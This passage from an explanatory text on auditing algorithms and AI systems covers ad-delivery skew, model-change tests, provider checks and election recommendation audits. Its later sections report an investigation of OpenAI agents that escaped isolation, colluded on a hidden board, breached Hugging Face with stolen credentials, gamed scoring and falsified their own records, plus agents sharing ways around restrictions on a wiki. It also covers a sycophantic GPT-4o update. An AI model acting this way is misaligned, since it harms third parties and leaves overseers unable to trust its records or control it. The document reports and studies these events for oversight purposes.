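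Automated test accounts, or sock puppets, give the auditor control over a user's whole history. Thirty accounts can follow the same newspapers and never click on anything, which no group of thirty people would do. But the results describe users who don't exist, and an operator may detect the accounts and shut them down. The design has still become common. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) lists many such audits, and notes that a data connection that earlier research relied on no longer offers the functions it needs.

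Volunteers who donate their data show an auditor what real people received, and an operator can't easily single them out. But people who volunteer for research on political bias may be unusually interested in politics. If a volunteer's feed is full of conservative posts, the auditor will also find it hard to tell whether the service favoured those posts or the volunteer had been clicking on them for years. Legal rights to platform data could make auditors less dependent on volunteers.

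Repeated queries can show that a service has changed. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 sets of language tests, running some tests daily and others monthly, because comparing two fixed versions misses changes that occur between them. It tracked how the answers changed but not why, which repeated queries alone cannot show.

### How Facebook chose who saw an advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, such as all adults in the United States, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever it has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the eligible ads. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how often people in general respond to the ad, and how interesting Facebook expects the viewer to find it.

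A Facebook ad could reach mostly men, even if the advertiser never asked for men, because women cost more to reach, because men click more often, or because Facebook predicts that men will be more interested. Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their own ads to separate these explanations (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

Ali and colleagues first varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, for the same ad aimed at the same audience. The people it reached were over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for them. In later comparisons, the researchers gave every ad the same budget and ran all the ads at the same time, so that the ads faced the same competition.

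They then compared an ad for bodybuilding with an ad for cosmetics. They didn't target either ad by sex, but the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. To find out which part of the ads caused the difference, they reduced both to a link and a blank picture, then put the other parts back separately. With only the links, the two audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the large gap.

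In another test, Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the two audiences had almost reversed, although men and women were clicking on the ads about as often as before. This suggested that Facebook was not simply learning from people's clicks. To check, they needed pictures that only a machine could read.

1. They chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women.
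2. They made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. On a white background it looked like a blank square, but the file still contained the picture. They could not use complete transparency, because Facebook recognised such files as identical and refused to accept them.
3. They aimed test ads at themselves and confirmed that the pictures appeared as white squares.
4. They ran 25 ads at once with the same text, link and budget. Ten had visible pictures, ten had nearly invisible ones and five had truly blank ones.

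When these ads were aimed at all American users, men made up about 60% of the people reached by the pictures chosen for men and about 45% of those reached by the pictures chosen for women. The proportions were about the same for the nearly invisible copies as for the visible originals. In a smaller audience the gap was narrower, at 43% against 39%, but still too large to attribute to chance.

The white squares looked the same to everyone, so people's reactions to the pictures could not have caused the difference. An automated component must have read the files and influenced who saw the ads. Ali and colleagues isolated its effect without access to Facebook's software by finding an input that affected the component but not the people.

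The researchers then tested whether this mattered for ads with real consequences. They advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience, using five different pictures for each. Facebook does not report the race of the people an ad reaches, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore built the audience from public voter records in North Carolina, taking white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, and used the reported regions to estimate race. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these regions.

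| Ads | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | Over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Jobs as a janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Jobs with taxi companies | 75% Black |
| Housing, depending on the ad | From 51% to over 72% Black |

The researchers ran each housing ad test again with the races swapped between regions, because a local preference for luxury flats might otherwise have looked like a racial difference.

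Ali and colleagues could not tell from these tests how the automated component worked, which features of a picture it responded to, or how much weight Facebook gave its predictions. They measured only their own ads, so they could not say how job ads in general reach people. They wrote of "skew" instead of discrimination because a difference between audiences is not always unlawful.

In March 2019, shortly before the study appeared, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to choose who could see ads for housing, jobs and credit. The study showed that such limits do not prevent skew in delivery, and could give delivery more influence because advertisers would start with wider audiences. A later settlement with the US Department of Justice, announced in June 2022, dealt with delivery itself. Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system to reduce the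 difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who actually see it. Meta began using the system in 2023, so the 2019 figures may not describe Facebook today.

### A mathematics test made only of primes

A well-designed input let Ali and colleagues rule out an explanation. A poorly chosen set of inputs can leave an auditor unable to tell two explanations apart, as happened when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. One task was to say whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly. On 500 numbers, the models gave these proportions of correct answers:

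| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described GPT-4's result as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. The result seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0%, although neither does any mathematics. If a fraction s of the numbers is prime, the first program scores s and the second scores 1 − s, so their scores are equal only when half the numbers are prime.

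The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out the problem in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the missing half of the test. They asked the same models about 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit alone. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always classified these numbers as prime, and the June version nearly always classified them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

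Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at testing whether numbers are prime, and that only their usual guess had changed. Even the March version often only appeared to work through the problem. When asked about 19,997, it listed all the primes it needed to try, then skipped the divisions and answered that none of those primes divided the number.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the primes in the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. This was a much smaller drop than in the original test, and the June score was close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

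The 84% is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, though the two seem to conflict. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, because (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84. Ordinary composites include many even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to spot, and Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these. The March version could probably recognise easy composites but not hard ones. The June version did worse on the mixed test because it called almost everything composite.

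Even the revised result doesn't prove that the June version had lost an ability, because the test measured its behaviour in response to one wording. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to reason step by step. The March version wrote 821 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". The June version might have done better with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes mostly from long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which a company can change with much cheaper training afterwards.

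The programming task had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code between the marks was correct.

The change still mattered to some users. If a company fed the model's replies straight into another program, its product could have suddenly stopped working, as the bank's assistant did when its new search could not read the new router's codes. Chen and colleagues were therefore right to recommend that businesses monitor the services they rely on. To find out whether a model has lost an ability, an auditor needs to use questions that cover both possible correct answers, word each question in several ways, and read the answers as well as check the score.

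### Checking which model a provider serves

A customer may also want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises. Many companies run copies of models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, and sell access through an API, which lets other software send questions and receive answers. A company can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely. This can change the replies, and the company may never tell its customers.

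*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a provider is serving an unaltered model by comparing a collection of the provider's replies with a collection from a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same model, replies from different collections should resemble each other as much as replies from the same collection do. Comparing individual replies wouldn't work, because even an unaltered model usually gives different replies to the same question.

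To measure resemblance, they count the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test statistic, called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy or MMD, is then

MMD = (average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the provider's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two).

Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "the bank opens" and "the bank closes", while the provider's answers are "a bank opens" and "a branch opens". The trusted replies match in two positions, and so do the provider's. Between the collections there are four possible pairs, with 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. This gives

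MMD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To see whether chance could explain this, we can compare the real division of the four replies into pairs with the other two possible divisions. The real one gives 2, and the others each give −1. With only three possible divisions, the real one would give the largest value a third of the time by chance, so four replies are far too few to rule out chance.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected about ten replies per prompt from each source. They compared only replies to the same prompt. When they altered models themselves, for example by quantising them or adding hidden watermarks, the test detected the changes at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision.

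The test always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except for some pairs of closely related Llama models, which it told apart about 75% of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time after a model had trained only once on 1,000 new examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested four Llama models sold by nine companies, for a total of 31 combinations of model and provider. Eleven of these combinations gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published models. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the largest differences was in Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, whose replies differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the replies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

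Quantisation, a watermark or a software mistake could each have caused these eleven differences, and the test cannot distinguish between them, so the results do not show that anyone committed fraud. Larger differences in the distribution of replies tended to go with larger gaps in accuracy on programming tasks, but a different distribution isn't always worse. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of Together AI's models passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Gao and colleagues released their software and much of their data, so others can repeat the test.

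The method needs trustworthy replies to compare with. For a model that nobody can download, a customer can save replies from the same service and compare them with later ones, but this detects only changes since the first sample. The customer can also use the developer's own service as the standard. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this to examine "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. It tested three of them, in eight combinations of service and model. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. A separate method that identifies models by their characteristic replies gave broadly similar results.

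*Real Money, Fake Models* also warns that passing the test does not certify a provider. As with the 3/n bound, the result applies only to the kind of question the auditor asked, and a dishonest service could send harder or longer questions to a cheaper model. To check its assistant this way, the bank would need to test the language model directly, since a new filter or system prompt would also change the replies.

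### What X and TikTok recommended before an election

Recommendation systems are harder to audit because what they show depends on each user's history, and auditors have no trusted copy to compare them with. During the 2024 US presidential election, several research teams used automated accounts to address the first problem.

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) opened 120 accounts on X. Thirty followed left-leaning politicians and news outlets, thirty right-leaning ones, thirty a balance of both, and thirty nobody. None clicked on, replied to or shared anything. From early October to mid-November, a program saved each account's "For You" timeline four times a day, collecting 9.79 million posts in total.

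Posts near the top of a timeline are more likely to catch a reader's eye, so Ye and colleagues gave them more weight. For a timeline of 500 posts, the weight of the post in position r was

p(r) = 1.009 × e^(−0.0120 × r).

The first post therefore counts for almost 1 and the hundredth for about 0.3. This curve is based on research into how views are distributed on TikTok and YouTube, so it is only a rough guess at what readers of X notice.

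X showed more content from the right than from the left to the accounts that followed nobody. The table gives each side's share of weighted exposure among the accounts X recommended most. The rest of the exposure went to accounts with no clear leaning.

| Accounts recommended most | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.16% | 12.92% |
| Top 50 | 35.26% | 22.34% |
| Top 100 | 31.39% | 20.83% |

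For the partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as a baseline. If somebody's posts had a weighted exposure of 5 per thousand in left-leaning timelines and 3 per thousand in balanced ones, the amplification would be (5 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Adding 1 to both figures keeps the ratio from becoming huge when somebody hardly appears in the balanced timelines. Partisan timelines showed more of their own side's commentators and less of the other side's. The effect was slightly stronger on the left, where the favoured accounts were amplified by 36.76% on average, compared with 30.29% on the right.

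X's default recommendations leaned right, but following a few left-leaning accounts was enough to produce a strongly left-leaning timeline, so "X favours the right" is too simple a summary. The default lean could also have arisen without any rule about politics, if right-leaning accounts posted more during those weeks or attracted more replies and the system promoted popular posts. Ye and colleagues add that the results may not apply to quieter periods or to users who interact with posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports another 2025 audit of X that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

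Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tried to test the explanation from popularity with a larger experiment on TikTok, reported in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. They created 21 new accounts each week for 27 weeks, and disguised the internet connection and the phone's location to make the accounts appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, an account watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended, in batches of ten, an hour apart to avoid detection. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the first day's videos and served as a comparison.

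The researchers used three language models to label the videos by majority vote. On average, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content favourable to their own party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other party. The same pattern appeared in all three states.

TikTok shut down some accounts and others lost their connections, so only 323 of the 567 runs met Ibrahim and colleagues' conditions. To keep the comparison fair, the team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and counted only as many recommendations for each pair as the less active account had received. The labels came from transcripts, which were available for just 22.8% of the different videos. A check on a sample of the videos without transcripts found no significant difference in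 their political balance.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the skew by simulating recommendation systems that chose videos according to likes, views, comments, shares or followers. None produced a skew as large as the real one. TikTok might also use a measure outsiders cannot see, such as how long people keep watching. They calculated that, to explain the skew, the gap between the parties on such a measure would have to be 98 times the gap in likes.

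That figure is not decisive, because 98 times a very small gap might not be large. Among the fifty biggest channels on each side, the median Republican channel had 18.5 million likes and the median Democratic channel had 17.9 million. That difference is small, though the calculation used videos, not channels. TikTok's system may also respond to topics more than opinions. Democratic channels often used the hashtag "#trump", so an account that watched their videos might have looked like it belonged to someone who wanted to see more about Trump.

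*Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. In PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election*, Ibrahim describes the effect as anti-Democratic content reaching Democratic accounts rather than a general increase in Republican content. The team's earlier audit of YouTube found a lean to the left, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, so its method does not always show a skew in the same direction.

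Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 automated accounts during the same election and collected 217,064 different videos for *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*. They studied how TikTok responds to a user's interest in news and politics, so their audit complements the first more than it repeats it. No one can now repeat the first audit exactly, because the election is over. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue into January 2025 but stopped on 11 November, when TikTok improved its detection of automated accounts.

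### What X's published code adds

Outsiders can also compare X's behaviour with the part of its code that it published in 2023, as Twitter. According to Ye and colleagues, the recommendation system gathers posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, using data on who follows whom and who responds to what. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post, and further rules and filters adjust the result.

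| Question | Published code | Automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Where do posts from strangers come from? | Records of follows and responses | No answer |
| What does the ranking aim for? | Responses such as replies and likes | At most a guess from popular posts |
| What does a new user see? | No answer | More from the right than the left in late 2024 |
| Do partisans see more of their own side? | No answer | Yes, by 30% to 37% on average for the favoured accounts |

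Nobody could answer the last two questions from the code, because the answers depend on the trained parameters and on what people were posting at the time. If a neural network trained to predict responses favours a political party, it does so because of patterns in its training data. No line of code mentions the party, so somebody reading the code would find nothing wrong. Still, without the code it would be harder to see why popularity is such a plausible explanation for the skew.

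The share of posts on X that come from accounts a user does not follow shows how code and behaviour can differ. Based on the published design, Cen and Alur put this share at half of a user's timeline. Ye and colleagues report that an audit using data from volunteers found 37% in 2023. In their own 2024 audit, automated accounts set up as partisan or balanced received between 56% and 62%, and those that followed nobody necessarily received 100%. All of these figures may be correct, because the automated accounts followed very few people, which probably left X with fewer posts to show from accounts they followed, and the company may have changed the system between the two audits.

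Auditors can also use published code to decide what to test. Ye and colleagues suspect that X gives paying subscribers extra prominence, as its owner Elon Musk has claimed. An auditor who found such a rule in the code could open pairs of similar accounts, buy a subscription for one account in each pair, and compare how often the two accounts' posts reach strangers. If there were no difference, the rule might not be in use, or later steps might cancel its effect.

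Outsiders cannot easily check whether the code X published is the code it runs, because the code alone is not enough to reproduce X's recommendations. If they also had the trained parameters and the same data, they could run their own copy and compare its recommendations with X's, much as Gao and colleagues compare a provider's replies with those of a trusted model.

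## Investigations of failures: reconstructing what a system did

Because an investigator can no longer choose what to send the system after a failure, they have to work backwards from the records, complaints and memories it left behind. The company that runs the system has far more of these than anyone outside it, but the cause can still be hard to find.

### Two companies examine their own products

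In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time. All three were in the software that runs the models, not in the models' parameters.

| Fault | What users could notice |
|---|---|
| A router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts | Poor answers, often several in a row |
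| A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips | A Thai or Chinese character in an English answer, or an obvious mistake in code |
| An error in the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips | Strange choices of words, because the software sometimes dropped the likeliest one |

Anthropic runs the same models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and the faults affected these at different rates. So one user might get a string of bad answers while another, with similar questions, got none. Together, the complaints looked like a vague general decline. They rose sharply in late August, after a routine change in how the system distributed requests had made the router fault much more common. The engineers did not at first connect the rise with this change.

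Users noticed the decline, which Anthropic's regular tests had missed, although no user could have worked out any of the causes. The tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still do well on them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had met the problems. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

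In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so the testers had no score to set against the good ones. OpenAI relied on the test scores and the trial and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

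A trial that measures whether people like the answers is a poor way to catch a model that is too agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had together caused the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as had the bank's new router and new search, which failed only when combined.

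Both companies admitted embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable. But each company decided what to examine and what to publish, and no outsider could compare their accounts with the records.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders did get to see such records. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when many of them got around the restrictions meant to isolate them. These agents exchanged messages on a shared board, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and in some cases falsified parts of their own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why.

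Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their methods in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six. They agreed on seven questions with the company:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI put them to use or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
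3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted in that proposal, which was much more than its staff received.

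| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one message board and one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
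| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with further writing and editing elsewhere |

This was mostly what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The investigators had access to records and people but hardly any opportunity to experiment. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the team used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

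### Turning raw records into a history

The board's records came to about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, each of which the agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the files and counting the remaining messages, the investigators had over 70,000 separate items.

Many of the agents' messages made little sense alone, because the agents wrote in a terse private jargon. During the first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing, was a stage in some large project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name. They understood much more when they traced each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, because the transcripts showed what each agent had been trying to do at the time.

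The investigators also needed times to put events in order. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The agents had sometimes checked a clock or received a timestamped reply from a website, which gave the investigators some fixed points. They estimated the other times by assuming that steps between two fixed points took equal time. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300, they would place step 250 at 14:05.

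Wijk and colleagues tested this method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. They note that these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because agents tended to check the time in clusters, and a hidden time in a cluster is easy to estimate. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and those they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

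### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator who receives a thousand transcripts from a company needs to know how many others exist. The company can tell them, but the message board offered a way to check, because it was a separate record of the same events. The investigator could pick messages from the board at random and look for their authors in the transcripts. A message with no author there would show that a transcript, or part of one, was missing.

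The investigators chose 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They first ran this test on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with a much larger sample, traced a quarter of about 300 messages about the attack, and estimated that the true share was around 30%.

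The investigators had therefore been trying to understand the attack from less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find important evidence quickly, but it favoured what the company already knew about. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the name of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This search did not require anyone to decide in advance which agents mattered.

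| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The great majority of activity on the board |

On the final set, the analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages. For six more, it found only the agent behind the message or an agent whose program had probably sent it. Most of these six came from missing parts of the transcripts. It could not trace the remaining message.

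Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This is a little stronger than the sample alone can support. If p is the share of messages whose author is missing, the chance of finding at most one such message among 100 is

(1 − p)^100 + 100 × p × (1 − p)^99.

This falls to 5% when p is about 4.7%. By the standard used earlier for clean tests, the sample shows that at least 95.3% of messages came from agents in the data, if the analyst's six uncertain matches were right.

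The data can include nearly every agent and still lack part of what each one did. In a sample of 100 messages, only 93 had a matching action in the data. The investigators estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but with a sample of this size the true figure could be as low as 87%.

A random sample of messages measures the share of activity, not the share of agents. An agent that wrote 1,000 messages was 500 times as likely to supply any given message in the sample as one that wrote two. Agents that only read the board could not appear in the sample, and neither could messages sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it closely. They also found signs that agents had exchanged some information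 elsewhere.

### Records that may be false

Even a complete record can be wrong. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small trials of the method and easy to recognise.

It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because a skilful forgery would have been difficult to recognise. Wijk and colleagues argue that a falsification that left no trace would have taken much more skill than these crude trials, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. They found none, and they saw no messages on the board announcing a greater success, although they did not look thoroughly. On this argument, extensive forgery is unlikely, but they accept that they cannot rule it out.

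The board could also have lost messages. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete entries, though the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. But OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by then agents had gained much wider control over the software that held it.

Ashby assumed that an experimenter with a sealed box keeps his own record of inputs and outputs. Here the system under investigation had been able to write to part of the record. The best protection was to have several records, such as the board, the transcripts and the accounts of Hugging Face and OpenAI, because a lie would have to appear in all of them to go unnoticed.

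### Investigators who had to trust AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The main method was a sweep, in which the AI analyst searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Another analyst then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones and wrote a summary. The team ran twelve sweeps on the full set. The figure of about 700 agents joining the attack comes from one of these sweeps, so it is the number of transcripts that a model classified as showing this.

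Such counts depend heavily on how the behaviour is defined. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50%. Another sweep, for agents that considered warning humans about what was happening, returned ten examples. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents gave a warning.

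The analysts also made plain mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and buried the important findings. The team checked as much as it could by hand, but transcript passages often made no sense without a lot of context, which the team also had to get from an analyst.

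A more troubling fault was that the analysts tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the dominant problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as something innocuous. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which the team asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the agent had approval from the board. As Semafor pointed out, this board consisted of the other agents in the plot, so its approval was no evidence that the change was legitimate.

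This bias probably made the agents look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable about the agents' motives and may exaggerate how impressive and well organised the agents were. They also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself one of the two models involved in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. They never caught it lying in its analysis, but they doubted that they would have noticed.

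Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He mainly concluded that nobody has good methods for understanding what large groups of AI agents are doing or trying to do. The writer Robin Sloan objects that a model reading documents to answer a set of questions answers only those questions, whereas a person reading them also comes away with new ones.

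The investigation partly supports his view. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified records, which the team discovered only in follow-up work. A later sweep specifically for tampering found the 96 cases but missed others, including one by the agent that had founded the board. The AI analysts were somewhat like the investigator agent in *AuditBench*, which often had good evidence but did not recognise what it meant. However, when the team asked an analyst to search for anything interesting, it found some real examples of conflict between agents that no one had asked about, although many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

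Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. AI's help was clearly worth having for the basic outline of events, because several records agree on it and a person can check a date or a message. Claims about how rare something was, or what the agents intended, depend much more on the analysts' judgement.

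### What the investigators could not ask

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run counterfactual tests, the most direct way to find a cause.

Perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken in the way the exercise requires. Agents given an impossible task had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues say that this led many of them to the message board. The explanation fits the transcripts well, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it by giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared.

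The investigators relied on the written reasoning in the transcripts to determine the agents' motives. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercises, but the transcripts suggested that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. It would have been very hard to tell these motives apart from Hugging Face's server logs alone. But a model's stated reasons may omit something that affected its decision, as with the loan assessments that never mentioned a postcode. The investigators did not have the model, so they could not check for this by varying the circumstances.

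The investigators were also restricted to the agreed dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine these events. They also had to leave aside whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether its planned remedies would work.

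OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, though the investigators risk their reputations by saying it.

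OpenAI was still investigating and its understanding was changing too, so it had no finished account to hide or reveal. At one point it was repeating METR's test on its own data to find out how much of the attack the selected transcripts covered. The investigators' view changed just as much. Cotra told The Indian Express that they grasped some big points, such as the complex way the agents had organised themselves, only on their last day at OpenAI's offices. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, its report would have described a much simpler incident.

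OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in less depth, so for most of that time the public has only the company's account and whatever traces the agents left on the open internet.

### A forgotten wiki

Some of those traces were on an Austrian-run, German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. In May and June 2026, AI agents wrote about 18,000 posts there, sharing answers to timed research tasks and ways around their restrictions. Outsiders used the wiki's public edit history to recover most of the pages its administrator had deleted, and published the results at collusion.wiki.

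The outsiders first had to show who ran the agents. They put together several kinds of evidence, each of which has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's | Why it is not enough by itself |
|---|---|
| Agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose a name |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service | OpenAI uses that service, but so do many other companies |
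| Addresses used by ChatGPT's page-reading tool usually requested the same pages within minutes | OpenAI's customers can use this tool too |
| Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped on 22 June | The agents might have stopped for another reason |

The first three would also fit a customer running OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers, but collusion.wiki gives reasons to doubt that explanation. The agents used over 3,700 different names in six weeks, which suggests an operation unusually expensive for a customer. They also tried things that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked. The timing of the visits is the hardest to explain if a customer ran the agents, because they had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days and then made edits on only two more.

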